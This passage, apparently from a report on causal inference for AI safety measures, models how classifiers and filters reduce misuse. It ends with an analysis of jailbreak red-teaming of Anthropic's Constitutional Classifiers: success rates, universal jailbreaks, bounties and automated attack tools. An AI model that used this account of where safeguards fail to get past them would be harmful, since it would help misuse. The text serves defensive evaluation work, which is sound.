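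An analyst who can explain any surprising result as a complicated intervention will never find out that the network is wrong. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* discusses this circularity and suggests, as one solution, requiring every action to be a perfect intervention. A result that no perfect intervention could produce would then show that the network is wrong. This requirement is too strict for most safety rules. A workable alternative is to write down, before a rule takes effect, which tables it should change and by how much.

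### Adding the decision to the network

An analyst can put all these actions into one network by giving Pearl's switch one state for each row of the table of interventions. The classifier's table then has a row for each combination of switch state and hazard, filled with the percentages above. The software returns 4.0% with the switch at "companies choose" and 3.6% with it at "subsidy".

Programs usually require a probability for each state of the switch. Any positive values work, as long as the user always selects a state before reading a result. If the user leaves the switch unset and enters "classifier present" as evidence, the program will infer backwards which policy was probably in force and how hazardous the deployment probably is.

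The switch has an arrow only to the classifier, on the assumption that no policy changes the mix of hazards or the four risks in the original table. An analyst who doubts either part of this assumption can correct the model by adding the missing arrow and filling in the larger table.

An influence diagram also treats the switch as a decision and adds a node for costs. Suppose that serious misuse costs a company $5 million and a classifier costs $100,000 a year. In a high-hazard deployment, the classifier prevents 12 points of risk, worth $600,000 a year, so the company should install it. In any other deployment, it prevents one point, worth $50,000 a year, so the company should not. A company that does not know which kind of deployment it has should use the average of 4.3 points, worth $215,000 a year, and install the classifier.

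Some decisions change the cost of harm but not its probability. Insuring against misuse does not make it less likely, just as taking an umbrella does not affect whether it rains. In the diagram, insurance therefore has an arrow only to the cost node, and it does not count as a reduction in risk.

### Attackers who try again or go elsewhere

People may respond to a safeguard in ways that change its effect. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents, roughly, as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions influenced the world differently. By this definition, we should expect adaptation from a thief, who may try the next door after finding one locked, but not from a river held back by a flood wall.

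People can adapt to a safeguard only if they know about it. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes interventions that people learn of before choosing how to act from those they do not. In its example, a worker who may be hard-working or lazy decides whether to go to university, and a firm's hiring system sees that choice but not the worker's character. If somebody secretly forces the worker to go, the hiring system keeps its old rule for graduates. If the firm knows that a lottery decides who goes, a degree is no longer a sign of hard work, and the firm's best policy is to offer the job whether or not the worker has a degree.

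A company that tests a filter secretly for a week learns how well it works against people who have not adapted to it. If a network has a single arrow from filter to misuse and its probability table comes from such a test, it will be wrong once the filter is public. The network has to include people's responses to the filter as variables downstream of it.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a filter stops 95% of single attempts to get dangerous help from an AI system. An actor who fails tries again, up to seven times in all. The chance that the filter stops all seven attempts is 0.95⁷ = 70%, so 30% of actors get through. Of the 70% that it stops, 40% get the same help elsewhere, which is 28% of all actors. In total, 58% still succeed, and the filter has cut success by 42%. In general,

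cut = qⁿ × (1 − d)

where q is the chance that the filter stops one attempt, n is the number of attempts, and d is the share of stopped actors who find another source.

This calculation assumes that every actor would have succeeded without the filter, that everyone is willing to make seven attempts, that attempts are independent, and that help from elsewhere is just as useful. It also assumes that the filter doesn't deter anyone from trying.

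| Assumption | Cut in the share of actors who succeed |
|---|---|
| One attempt, no other source | 95% |
| Seven attempts, no other source | 70% |
| One attempt, 40% of stopped actors go elsewhere | 57% |
| Seven attempts, 40% go elsewhere | 42% |
| As above, but the company bans actors after three attempts | 51% |
| As above with seven attempts, but the filter stops 99% of single attempts | 56% |
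| As above with a 95% filter, but the chance of getting through rises by one point with each attempt | 33% |

The filter may reduce success by more or less than the independence assumption implies. If an actor keeps sending the same request and the filter always gives it the same result, seven attempts are no better than one, and the filter cuts success by 57%. If actors learn from each refusal, they succeed more often than they would with independent attempts, as in the last row. When 40% of stopped actors can go elsewhere, even a flawless filter cuts success by only 60%. Finding q and n would require measurements of real filters, and d is probably the hardest of the three to estimate.

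The size of the reduction also depends on the population counted. The company can truthfully report that 70% fewer actors get dangerous help from its own system, while only 42% fewer get it from any source, because 40% of the stopped actors find help elsewhere. That 40% depends on what other companies do. If every provider installed an equally good filter, perhaps only 10% of the stopped actors would find help elsewhere, for instance from a model on their own computers, and the overall reduction would be 63%. One company's filter can thus protect more people when its competitors have filters too. Estimates that treat each company separately make the stable unit-treatment value assumption, which rules out this effect.

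### Rules that change the behaviour behind the data

Economists call the general problem the Lucas critique, after Robert Lucas, who set it out in 1976. A relationship estimated from past records reflects how people behaved under past policies, so it may break down when a new policy gives them reason to behave differently. In the classic example, past records showed low unemployment when inflation was high, which suggested that a government could reduce unemployment by accepting higher inflation. But once people expected the inflation, they built it into wages and prices, and the gain in employment did not last. It is less clear how much the critique matters in practice. Some tests have found that older economic models stayed stable through changes in policy, though such tests can easily miss instability.

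The best-known case in safety regulation is the set of US rules that, from the late 1960s, required cars to have seat belts, padded dashboards, collapsible steering columns and other protective devices. Engineering studies implied that highway deaths would have been 20% higher without them. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that the rules had not reduced deaths, because better-protected drivers took more risks. To cancel the benefit, drivers would have needed to have about a fifth more crashes of the same severity. Peltzman's figures over time showed fewer deaths among people in cars, offset by more pedestrian deaths and more non-fatal accidents, as one would expect if drivers had become less careful. However, his comparison between states did not show this pattern. He also projected the number of deaths without the rules from earlier years, so an error in the projection would look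 like a change in driving.

Later evidence on seat belts suggests otherwise. In a 2003 study of belt use and deaths across the United States, Alma Cohen and Liran Einav used the introduction of belt laws to separate the effect of belts from the kind of driver who wears one. They found that belts saved lives, though fewer than the government had estimated, and found no significant evidence that belted drivers became more dangerous to others. Together, the two studies suggest that full offsetting is unlikely for belts, but some offsetting remains possible with other devices.

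An analyst who has no data on offsetting can still calculate how much of it would cancel the benefit. For classifiers, the response to allow for is that companies open their models to riskier uses. The network then needs a second hazard variable, for the hazard after installation, with arrows from the original hazard and from the classifier. Universal installation would leave the risk at today's 4.0% if the share of high-hazard deployments rose to h, where

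0.08h + 0.01(1 − h) = 0.0402

which gives h = 43%. The rule would therefore reduce misuse as long as the high-hazard share, now 30%, stayed below 43%. People who know the industry may be able to judge whether such a rise is plausible even if they cannot predict the share itself.

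## Estimating a safeguard's effect from records and expert judgement

Once the analyst has fixed the action, the population and the baseline, she needs evidence of the effect. Random assignment gives the most trustworthy evidence. Records that include the important common causes of the safeguard and the harm are next best. If one of these causes is missing, she can sometimes still estimate the effect if chance partly determined who got the safeguard. Otherwise she can only estimate a range for the effect from the records.

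### Random and staggered introduction

If a lottery decides which deployments get a classifier, the raw misuse rates of the two groups estimate the 3.1% and 7.4% directly, but it can be difficult to find enough deployments. An 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level requires about 420 deployments in each group. If serious misuse were ten times rarer, it would require about 4,400. A lottery among only high-hazard deployments, where the classifier prevents more misuse, requires about 130 in each group. *Fostering the Ecosystem of AI for Social Impact Requires Expanding and Strengthening* (2025) recommends doing this calculation, called a power analysis, before any trial of a deployed algorithm, and publishing the trial plan before collecting data.

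Random assignment also means withholding protection from some people. Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West (2022) give this as a reason why social media platforms rarely randomise moderation in *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines*. Harmful posts from unmoderated users would stay up, and malicious users could exploit the lack of moderation.

Introducing a safeguard in stages weakens the objection. A company that cannot install classifiers everywhere at once can choose the order at random, then compare the deployments that already have one with those still waiting. The comparison has to cover the same months for both groups. Suppose attacks double in July, the same month a company installs classifiers everywhere. Misuse falls from 3.7% in the first half of the year to 3.1% in the second, which looks like a cut of 16%. If the company had instead installed them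 in a randomly chosen half of its deployments in January, it would have seen misuse of 1.55% in those deployments and 3.7% in the rest over the first six months, which gives the true cut of 58%.

When an AI system chooses its output partly at random, its logs can be used to estimate causal effects. *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms* (2026) uses logs that contain the content a user saw, content the system could have shown instead, and the relative probability of the two. Since chance decided between them, an unrecorded common cause does not bias the comparison. However, the method estimates the effect of a feature as the system produces it. If a chatbot's more cautious answers also tend to be shorter, the estimated effect of caution includes the effect of brevity. A developer who can run the system offline can experiment directly. *Replication of Agentic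 Security Events* (2026), for example, reruns incidents involving AI agents with and without the suspected hazard.

### Adjusting for recorded common causes

Without a lottery, the analyst can compare deployments that are equally hazardous and then average over hazard. The formula for this follows in three steps. By the rules of probability, the risk after an intervention is an average over the levels of hazard h:

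P(Y | do(S)) = Σ P(Y | do(S), h) × P(h | do(S))

Installing a classifier does not change how hazardous a deployment is, so P(h | do(S)) is just P(h):

P(Y | do(S)) = Σ P(Y | do(S), h) × P(h)

And once hazard is fixed, no back-door path is open between classifier and misuse, so seeing a classifier and installing one give the same risk:

P(Y | do(S)) = Σ P(Y | S, h) × P(h)

This is the adjustment formula, and every term on its right-hand side is a frequency that ordinary records can supply. Suppose the records cover 10,000 deployments like those in the misuse-classifier example.

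| Group | Deployments | Serious misuse | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-hazard, classifier | 2,700 | 216 | 8% |
| High-hazard, no classifier | 300 | 60 | 20% |
| Other, classifier | 1,400 | 14 | 1% |
| Other, no classifier | 5,600 | 112 | 2% |

Weighting these rates by the shares of the two kinds of deployment, 30% and 70%, gives 3.1% with a classifier and 7.4% without, the same as the truncated product formula gives. The raw rates are still 5.6% with a classifier and 2.9% without.

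Field records of equipment need the same correction. *A Structural Causal Model for Electronic Device Reliability* (Stefanini, Nikiforova and Berni, 2025) models devices whose users prefer certain components and surface finishes where the air is humid. Humidity also affects how the devices' electrical resistance changes with age, and this change eventually makes them fail. The paper therefore averages over humidity to estimate the effect of the finish. It tests the model only on synthetic data.

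The analyst does not need to record every common cause, as long as adjusting for the variables she does record closes the back-door paths. *A Crash Course in Good and Bad Control* (Cinelli, Forney and Pearl, 2019) includes cases where adjusting for a variable on the path closes it. If companies decide whether to use classifiers based only on a written risk rating, adjusting for the rating is enough, even if nobody knows what went into it.

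### Simpson's paradox and what to leave out

The raw and adjusted rates here point in opposite directions, an instance of Simpson's paradox, as in the kidney-stone data earlier. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021) reproduces the example that gave the paradox its name, in which half of the patients recover with or without treatment. Yet 61% of treated men recover against 57% of untreated men, and 44% of treated women against 40% of untreated women. The overall rates are equal because men, who recover more often, are less likely to get the treatment. Weighting the rates for each sex by the 20 men and 32 women in the data gives a recovery rate of 51% with the treatment and 47% without.

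A reversal is possible only if the rates with and without the safeguard overlap. In the classifier example they do, because high-hazard deployments with a classifier (8%) do worse than other deployments without one (2%). If the worst rate with a classifier were lower than the best rate without one, no mix of deployments could make the classifier look harmful. A reversal is also impossible if hazard and classifier use are uncorrelated, which assigning classifiers by lottery achieves on average. The encyclopedia cites simulations in which reversals occurred in at most about 3% of randomly generated tables. They should be more common in data on safeguards, because people install safeguards where the hazard is high.

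An analyst cannot tell from the records alone whether to adjust for hazard, because she needs to know whether the hazard or the classifier came first, and the numbers are the same either way. Suppose that the hazard in those 10,000 records was recorded at the end of the year, and that the companies with classifiers had opened their models to riskier uses because they felt protected. Hazard is then a consequence of the classifier. If nothing else influences both classifier and misuse, the raw figures are the right ones, and installing a classifier raises the risk from 2.9% to 5.6%. Adjusting for hazard would remove the route by which the classifier does harm and give a 58% cut in risk.

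The analysis should also not adjust for consequences of the harm. Suppose that a lottery assigns classifiers, and that investigators later examine 90% of the deployments that suffered serious misuse and 5% of the rest. Among the investigated deployments, 37% of those with a classifier and 59% of those without had suffered misuse, so the classifier appears to cut misuse by 38% when it actually cuts it by 58%. Restricting the data to investigated cases creates the same bias as adjusting for whether a case was investigated. *The magnitude and direction of collider bias for binary variables* (2016) uses "collider bias" for both.

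Adjusting for everything known before installation can also mislead. Suppose that companies with large compliance budgets attend a security conference, and so do companies that attackers have recently targeted. Large budgets also make companies more likely to install classifiers, and recent attacks predict further misuse. Attendance affects neither classifier use nor misuse, but comparing only companies that attended makes budgets and attacks correlated, which creates a non-causal association between classifiers and misuse. *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024), a textbook, suggests adjusting only for earlier variables that cause the treatment or the outcome. That rule correctly excludes the conference, though it still allows one kind of variable that makes the estimate worse.

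### When a common cause is missing from the records

That variable, called an instrument, influences who has the safeguard but has no other connection with the harm. In the earlier invented example, half the developers are careful, but now nobody has recorded which. Half of the careful developers and half of the careless ones have a cloud contract that includes safeguard S for free. The rest choose for themselves, as before.

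| | Share with S | Yearly rate of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Contract includes S | 100% | 3.0% |
| Contract does not | 50% | 5.1% |

The contract lowers harm by 2.1 percentage points but changes whether a developer has S in only half of cases. S therefore lowers risk by 2.1 / 0.5 = 4.2 points, from 8.4% to 4.2%, for developers who would not have it without the contract. For a regulator considering a mandate, this figure is more useful than the average effect on all developers, which is 3 points and which the instrument does not identify.

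The method needs a contract that changes who has S, shares no causes with harm, affects harm only through S, and never leads a developer to go without S. Records can confirm only the first condition. Small violations of the others can cause large errors, because the method divides by the change in the share of developers with S. If the contract raises that share by 50 points but also brings activity logs that lower harm by half a point, the estimate overstates S's effect by one point. If the contract raised the share by only 5 points, the same logs would make the estimate overstate the effect by 10 points.

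The adjustment formula should not include the contract. Comparing all developers with and without S, ignoring contracts, gives an apparent risk reduction of 69%, while the true reduction is 50%. Holding the contract fixed raises the apparent reduction to 79%. That comparison is possible only among developers who chose for themselves whether to have S, since all the others have it. It removes the differences in S caused by the contract, which are harmless, so carefulness explains more of the differences that remain. According to *On a Class of Bias-Amplifying Variables that Endanger Effect Estimates* (2012), adjusting for an instrument always increases this kind of bias in linear models.

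Automated safeguards often act when a score passes a threshold, which provides something close to an instrument. Facebook's software scored comments for violence and incitement, hid those above one threshold and deleted those above a higher one. Comments just above and just below a threshold are similar, so which side they fall on is almost random. Because human reports and other systems led to some deletions below the threshold and prevented some above it, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues compared the jump in later behaviour at the threshold with the jump in the chance of intervention, as in an instrumental-variable analysis.

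A study of 412 million Facebook comments from the summer of 2022 found that automated deletion reduced later rule-breaking in threads of up to 20 comments, even by other participants. Users whose comments were deleted posted less for a while, then returned to their old rate but continued to break fewer rules. Hiding comments had small effects that were statistically indistinguishable from zero. These results apply only to comments near the thresholds for hiding or deletion, so they do not show the effect of deleting the most extreme comments. The study also counted only the rule-breaking comments that Facebook hid or deleted, which leaves out violations its systems missed.

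The front-door method, which Pearl set out in his 1995 paper, uses a variable on the way from safeguard to harm. Suppose that hazard is unrecorded, and that a classifier prevents misuse only by screening requests. Screening works at 90% of the companies that bought a classifier. It also happens at 20% of the others, because their cloud provider does it for reasons unrelated to hazard. With screening, the risk is 5% in high-hazard deployments and 0.5% in others, and without it 20% and 2%. The records show only these misuse rates:

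| | Requests screened | Not screened |
|---|---|---|
| Bought a classifier (41%) | 3.5% | 13.9% |
| Did not (59%) | 0.7% | 2.9% |

The effect of buying on screening is plain from the records, 90% against 20%, because hazard does not affect whether screening works. To get the effect of screening on misuse, the analyst adjusts for buying, which closes the path through hazard. The risk is 0.41 × 3.5% + 0.59 × 0.7% = 1.85% with screening, and 7.4% without. Combining the two steps,

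P(Y | do(bought)) = 0.9 × 1.85% + 0.1 × 7.4% = 2.4%

P(Y | do(not bought)) = 0.2 × 1.85% + 0.8 × 7.4% = 6.3%

The raw rates are 4.5% and 2.5%. The method fails if the classifier also works in some other way, such as by deterring attackers, or if high-hazard companies maintain their classifiers better. It also needs some companies in every cell of the table. If no company without a classifier had screening, the analyst could estimate only the effect on companies that have a classifier, by comparing those whose classifiers work with those whose classifiers are misconfigured.

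### Bounds and sensitivity analysis

Suppose hazard is unrecorded and there is no instrument or screening variable. In the records, 41% of deployments have a classifier, 2.3% of all deployments have one and suffer misuse, and 1.7% have none and suffer misuse. If every deployment had a classifier, the 2.3% would still suffer misuse, but we don't know what would happen to the 59% that currently have none. If none of them suffered misuse, the risk would be 2.3%, and if all of them did, it would be 2.3% + 59% = 61.3%. If no deployment had a classifier, the same reasoning gives a risk between 1.7% and 1.7% + 41% = 42.7%. The classifier might therefore prevent a lot of misuse or cause a lot, and more records of the same kind would not settle which.

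Assumptions narrow the range, and the analyst can add them one at a time.

| Assumption | Risk if all had a classifier | Risk if none had |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.3% to 61.3% | 1.7% to 42.7% |
| A classifier never causes misuse that would not have happened anyway | 2.3% to 4.0% | 4.0% to 42.7% |
| In addition, deployments that now have one would face a risk of at most 20% without it | 2.3% to 4.0% | 4.0% to 9.9% |

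In the last row, the reduction could be anywhere from zero to 77%, a range that includes the true value of 58%. The range is wide, but a reader can see how each assumption narrowed it and can reject one assumption without discarding the rest.

Sensitivity analysis starts instead from an estimate and asks how strong a missing common cause would have to be to overturn it. Among the invented developers, harm is 8.4 / 1.8 = 4.7 times as common without S as with it. Suppose that some unrecorded trait, such as carelessness, is a times as common among developers that lack S, and multiplies harm by b. It can inflate the ratio by at most

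ab / (a + b − 1)

Dividing 4.7 by this factor gives the smallest true ratio that fits the records.

| Trait is this many times as common without S | Trait multiplies harm by | S cuts risk by at least |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 71% |
| 3 | 3 | 61% |
| 4 | 5 | 46% |
| 8.8 | 8.8 | 0% |

The third row describes the example, in which 80% of developers without S and 20% of those with it are careless, and carelessness multiplies harm by five. The true cut of 50% is just above the minimum. To explain away the whole effect, a trait would have to be nearly nine times as common among developers without S as among those with it, and multiply harm by nearly nine. Someone who knows the industry can judge whether such a trait exists more easily than they can estimate the effect of S.

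### Gaps and distortions in the records

Adjustment fails when every deployment in a group has the safeguard, or none does. If every high-hazard deployment has a classifier, the records don't show how often such a deployment suffers misuse without one. If that rate is x, the risk if no deployment had a classifier is 0.7 × 2% + 0.3x, which could be anything from 1.4% to 31.4%. Statistical software may not warn about this. A model that assumes the same proportional effect everywhere will estimate from the other deployments that the classifier halves the risk, fill in 16% for x, and give a result of 6.2% with a narrow margin of error.

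Thin data cause a milder version of the problem. With 1,000 records instead of 10,000, only 30 high-hazard deployments lack a classifier, and six of them were misused. The 95% confidence interval for their misuse rate runs from about 8% to 39%, so the risk without any classifiers could be from 4% to 13%. The analyst may find more deployments like these in records from before the safeguard became standard. If not, she can report the effect on the other deployments and say that the effect on high-hazard ones is unknown.

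The safeguard can also change which incidents get recorded. Suppose a monitor cuts incidents from 10 to 5 per 1,000 deployments and raises the share that anybody notices from 30% to 90%.

| | True incidents per 1,000 | Share noticed | Recorded incidents per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the monitor | 10 | 30% | 3 |
| With the monitor | 5 | 90% | 4.5 |

If a monitor halves incidents but triples the detection rate, recorded incidents rise by half. They would fall only if the monitor prevented more than two thirds of incidents. Assigning the monitor at random does not solve this problem, because it affects detection wherever it is installed. The analyst has to divide the recorded counts by the detection rates, which she can estimate by planting known incidents and counting how many are detected. She can also use a second source that finds incidents independently. If staff reports find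 30 incidents, an outside audit finds 20, and 10 appear on both lists, the staff found half of the audit's incidents, which suggests a total of 60. If both sources tend to notice the same conspicuous cases, the true total is higher.

Public records of AI incidents mix even more factors together. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that a raw count combines the tendency to report, the amount of use and the harm per use. The main public databases collect news stories, so they favour dramatic events reported in English and give only a lower bound on the harm. Reporting laws add little to these records because, as of May 2026, those in the European Union and California covered narrow classes of systems and harms and did not require the authorities to publish the reports.

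Mengesha and colleagues' main example is conversations in which US users seek support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and the chatbot encourages those thoughts or fails to discourage them. One incident database had two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. From company statements and usage figures, the researchers estimate that conversations in which users sought this support rose from 4 million to 12 million, while those that went badly rose from 2.4 million to 4 million. The share that went badly therefore fell from 60% to 33%, although the total harm grew.

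They label this pattern "mitigating" and take it to suggest that existing safeguards are working. The evidence for the fall is weak because it comes from OpenAI's own figures for how often successive models gave undesired responses to difficult conversations, and they extend those figures to all chatbots. The fall also can't be attributed to any one safeguard, since the models and their users both changed between the two years. They also argue that trends are more robust than levels, because a constant reporting bias cancels out. This is correct for most comparisons over time, but not when the safeguard itself changes how many incidents people notice.

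### A battery that looked unreliable

A sample can also come from the wrong population, in which case the weights in the adjustment formula must come from elsewhere. Suppose the classifier records belong to an insurer, and 60% of its clients run high-hazard deployments. Averaging over the insurer's clients gives a risk of 5.2% with a classifier and 12.8% without. To estimate the risk across all deployments, the analyst should keep the insurer's four misuse rates but weight them using the 30% share of high-hazard deployments in the whole population.

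Hund and Schroeder, in *A causal perspective on reliability assessment*, apply this idea to an ageing battery. They worked at Sandia National Laboratories, which develops components for US nuclear weapons, and their example imitates a real case that they could not publish. The battery must deliver at least 26.8 volts with 98% reliability throughout its life. They simulated 200 tests spread evenly over 25 years, so they know that the true reliability at 25 years is 99%. Fitting a straight line to voltage against age gave an estimate of 85.0% at 25 years, with a 95% interval from 77.5% to 91.0%, so the battery appeared to fall well short of its requirement.

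The estimate was wrong because the tests put a heavier electrical load on the batteries than they carry in use, and nobody had recorded the load. On a scale from 0 to 1, loads clustered around 0.5 in use and towards 1 in the tests, and each unit of load lowered the voltage by 5 volts. More tests of the same kind would only have narrowed the interval around the wrong figure.

To correct the estimate, Hund and Schroeder treated load as missing data. They supplied the distribution of loads in the field and rough guesses at the loads in the tests and the effect of load on voltage (a loss of 4 volts per unit of load, give or take 2). They averaged over the field loads, as the adjustment formula requires. The estimate became 0.984, with an interval from 0.975 to 0.993.

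In a second version, a tester error made the load rise steadily over the years. Older batteries therefore faced heavier loads, so load was now a confounder as well, and the decline in voltage looked like the effect of age.

| Problem in the data | Estimate from voltage and age alone | Estimate after correction | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests use heavier loads than the field | 0.850 (0.775 to 0.910) | 0.984 (0.975 to 0.993) | 0.99 |
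| Test loads also rise with age | 0.515 (0.400 to 0.630) | 0.992 (0.988 to 0.994) | 0.99 |

The corrections succeed because the guesses were close to the truth, as Hund and Schroeder acknowledge. The tests contain no information about load, so they could not have corrected a guess that was confident but wrong. The first corrected interval also includes values below 0.98, so it does not quite establish that the battery meets its requirement. The exercise does show that the original estimate depended heavily on an assumption nobody had examined.

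Whether to adjust for load also depends on the causal diagram. If ageing made the load rise, adjusting for load would hide part of the deterioration. Hund and Schroeder also calculated the value of gathering more information. In a variant with only 50 tests, knowing exactly how load affects voltage was worth more than 100 further tests, unless failures in service cost little compared with improving the battery immediately.

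### Asking experts

When records are missing, analysts ask experts, and the wording of the question determines which quantity the analysts get. An expert who knew everything about the misuse-classifier example would give different correct answers to the following questions.

| Question | Quantity | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Among deployments with a classifier, how many in a hundred suffer serious misuse in a year? | P(Y given S) | 5.6 |
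| If a lottery gave a classifier to a deployment picked at random, and nothing else changed, how likely would serious misuse be? | P(Y given do(S)) | 3.1% |
| How likely is serious misuse in a high-hazard deployment with a classifier, and in one without? | Both, since hazard is fixed | 8% and 20% |

People asked "If a deployment has a classifier, how likely is..." are likely to condition on the classifier rather than estimate the effect of adding it. Skovgaard-Olsen, Stephan and Waldmann, in *Conditionals and the Hierarchy of Causal Queries*, found that people accept "if A, then C" when A is evidence for C, even if A does not directly cause C, whereas "if A had not happened, C would not have happened" depends on a causal link. Shou and Smithson (2015), in *Effects of question formats on causal judgments and model evaluation*, found that the type of question substantially changed people's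 average judgement and how much they agreed with each other.

People can distinguish observing from intervening when the wording is clear. In *Seeing Versus Doing*, Waldmann and Hagmayer (2005) told students that a substance in chimpanzees' blood was thought to raise histamine levels and, through another substance, sonin levels. Histamine had no effect on sonin. The students saw records of 20 animals, half with high levels of all four substances and half with normal levels. They then predicted how many of 20 new animals would have high sonin.

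| What the students learn about the new animals | Correct answer | Average answer |
|---|---|---|
| A doctor finds high histamine in all of them | 20 | 17.4 |
| A doctor raises histamine in all of them | 10 | 8.5 |
| A doctor finds normal histamine in all of them | 0 | 3.0 |
| A doctor lowers histamine in all of them | 10 | 4.8 |

The students had never seen an intervention, yet their answers to the first two questions were close to correct. They did much worse when the doctor lowered histamine, and their answer was closer to what they would have expected from only observing a normal level. They had the same trouble in a second experiment with less regular data, where their average answer was 6.3 and the correct answer was 10. Waldmann and Hagmayer suspect that some students took "lowered" to mean below normal, an interpretation a few students mentioned.

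This weakness is worrying because a safeguard's value depends on what would happen without it. An expert who has seen that deployments without classifiers are rarely misused may conclude that removing a classifier would do little harm. The experimenters also gave the students the correct causal diagram, which experts usually lack.

The third question in the table is therefore the safest to ask. The expert gives a rate with and without the classifier for each level of hazard, and the analyst does the averaging. This avoids the ambiguity, provided that hazard is the only important common cause. Gansch and colleagues prefer to use experts for the arrows and data for the probabilities, because experts' probability estimates are prone to bias. When there are no data, the analyst can at least put the first two questions to the same expert. If the answers are identical, the analyst should ask why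 some companies install classifiers and others do not. If the expert then mentions hazard, they probably answered the first question both times.

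## What tests of AI safeguards measure

An AI developer can run the same attack attempts with a classifier on and off, instead of asking experts how often the classifier would stop an attack. This is an intervention, so the difference between the two success rates is the classifier's effect on those attempts. Estimating how much that effect reduces risk takes several more steps, most of which depend on quantities the test does not measure.

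### Switching a classifier on and off

The best-known test of this kind is in Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which describes classifiers that screen both users' requests and the model's answers for dangerous content. The researchers generated 10,000 jailbreaks, which are inputs designed to get past a model's safeguards, and tried them on Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Sonnet with and without the classifiers. The jailbreaks succeeded 86% of the time without the classifiers and 4.4% of the time with them.

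P(success | do(classifiers off)) = 86%

P(success | do(classifiers on)) = 4.4%

The classifiers therefore cut the success rate by 81.6 percentage points, or 95%. Anthropic also reported that the protected model refused over 95% of the attempts, but that figure includes the 14% that Claude refused without the classifiers. If Claude had refused half of the prompts by itself, the protected model could still have refused over 95% of them, but the classifiers would have cut the success rate by only 91%.

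With 10,000 prompts, the 4.4% rate has a margin of error of about 0.4 percentage points. A larger uncertainty is whether it applies to other prompts, versions of Claude or classifiers. The same rate could also mean that every prompt succeeds about one time in 23, or that 4.4% of the prompts always succeed and the others never do. If a few prompts always succeed, an attacker who has one of them can ask as many questions as they like. Developers therefore worry most about universal jailbreaks, which work on most questions in a dangerous field.

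The rate also depends on the definition of success. The grading instructions in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) count an answer as a success only if it covers a minimum number of the topics in a rubric. An answer just below the minimum counts as a failure even if it helps somewhat, and an answer that passes may still be worse than the model's best. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that one jailbreak lowered Claude Opus 4's score on a set of hard science questions from 74% to 32%, and another lowered it to 49%.

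*Constitutional Classifiers++* presents the successor to the 2025 system. Cunningham and colleagues tested it with red teams, people who attack a system to test it, instead of a fixed set of prompts. They divided the number of high-risk vulnerabilities the testers found by the number of queries. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets harmful answers to more than five of eight target questions. An answer is harmful if its rubric score is at least half that of an unprotected model's answer. Anthropic gives the number of queries for the final system.

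| System | Queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 queries | 95% interval for the rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design, with separate classifiers for requests and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | 0.010 to 0.032 |
| One classifier that reads request and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 0.001 to 0.032 |
| Two-stage version, with a cheap classifier in front | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | 0.003 to 0.021 |
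| Final system | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | 0.0001 to 0.028 |

The rates fall from top to bottom, but the counts are small and the intervals overlap. If the final system were no better than the earlier design, testers would have found an average of 3.7 vulnerabilities in 198,000 queries, and one or none about 12% of the time.

The comparison also changes more than the classifier. The earlier design protected Claude Sonnet 3.7, the next two systems protected Claude Opus 4, and the researchers changed the questions and the payments between rounds. Cunningham and colleagues think that the choice of model matters little, because earlier work found that robustness depends mainly on the classifier. They may well be right, but an on/off test would not need that assumption. Wrongful refusals are easier to measure, because harmless requests are plentiful. The final system refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic,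 compared with 0.38% for the 2025 version.

### Hours of effort

Red teams often report hours of effort rather than success rates, because a developer cannot list in advance all the attacks that people will invent.

| Test | Participants | Effort | Universal jailbreaks found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounty on a prototype, reported February 2025 | 183 | Over 3,000 hours in two months | 0 |
| Public demonstration, February 2025 | 339 | About 3,700 hours in a week | 1 |
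| Final successor system, reported January 2026 | Not stated | Over 1,700 hours | 0 |

Anthropic did not deploy the prototype in the top row because it refused too many harmless requests, so its result is for a safeguard that no customer had.

In the public demonstration, the number of hours per universal jailbreak depends on who is counted. Counting only the 339 participants who got past at least one of the eight questions gives 3,700 hours, while counting all 13,960 people who tried gives more than 10,000. Neither figure is the time an attacker needs, because many people searched in parallel and someone who copies a published jailbreak spends almost no time.

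Anthropic names two reasons why the demonstration was easier than a real attack. Participants learned at once from an automatic grader whether an answer was good enough, whereas a real attacker would have to try out the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although it could have patched them in a real deployment. The grader made mistakes, but Anthropic estimated that they changed the outcome of only 0.26% of submissions.

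Effort also depends on the attackers' tools. In October 2026, Anthropic reported that it had compared an automated red-teaming system with its human bounty hunters on eight questions and three generations of classifiers. The automated system beat the best human entry in 23 of the 24 combinations and matched it in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had run for weeks to months. Similarly, Cunningham and colleagues found no universal jailbreak of their two-stage version in the bounty, but experts outside the bounty found some with automated tools and a great deal of work. A figure such as "thousands of hours" therefore describes the effort of the people tested, using the tools they had that year.

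A red-team exercise that tests a model only with the safeguard on estimates P(success | do(safeguard on)), or the effort needed to succeed under that condition. The safeguard's effect also depends on how much effort the same people would need with it off. For many unprotected models they would need almost none, because effective jailbreaks are public, but the tester should still measure that effort.

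### Trials of people with and without AI

A safeguard can only prevent harm that the AI would otherwise have helped to cause. To estimate how much the AI helps, researchers run uplift trials, which compare people who have access to an AI model with people who do not.

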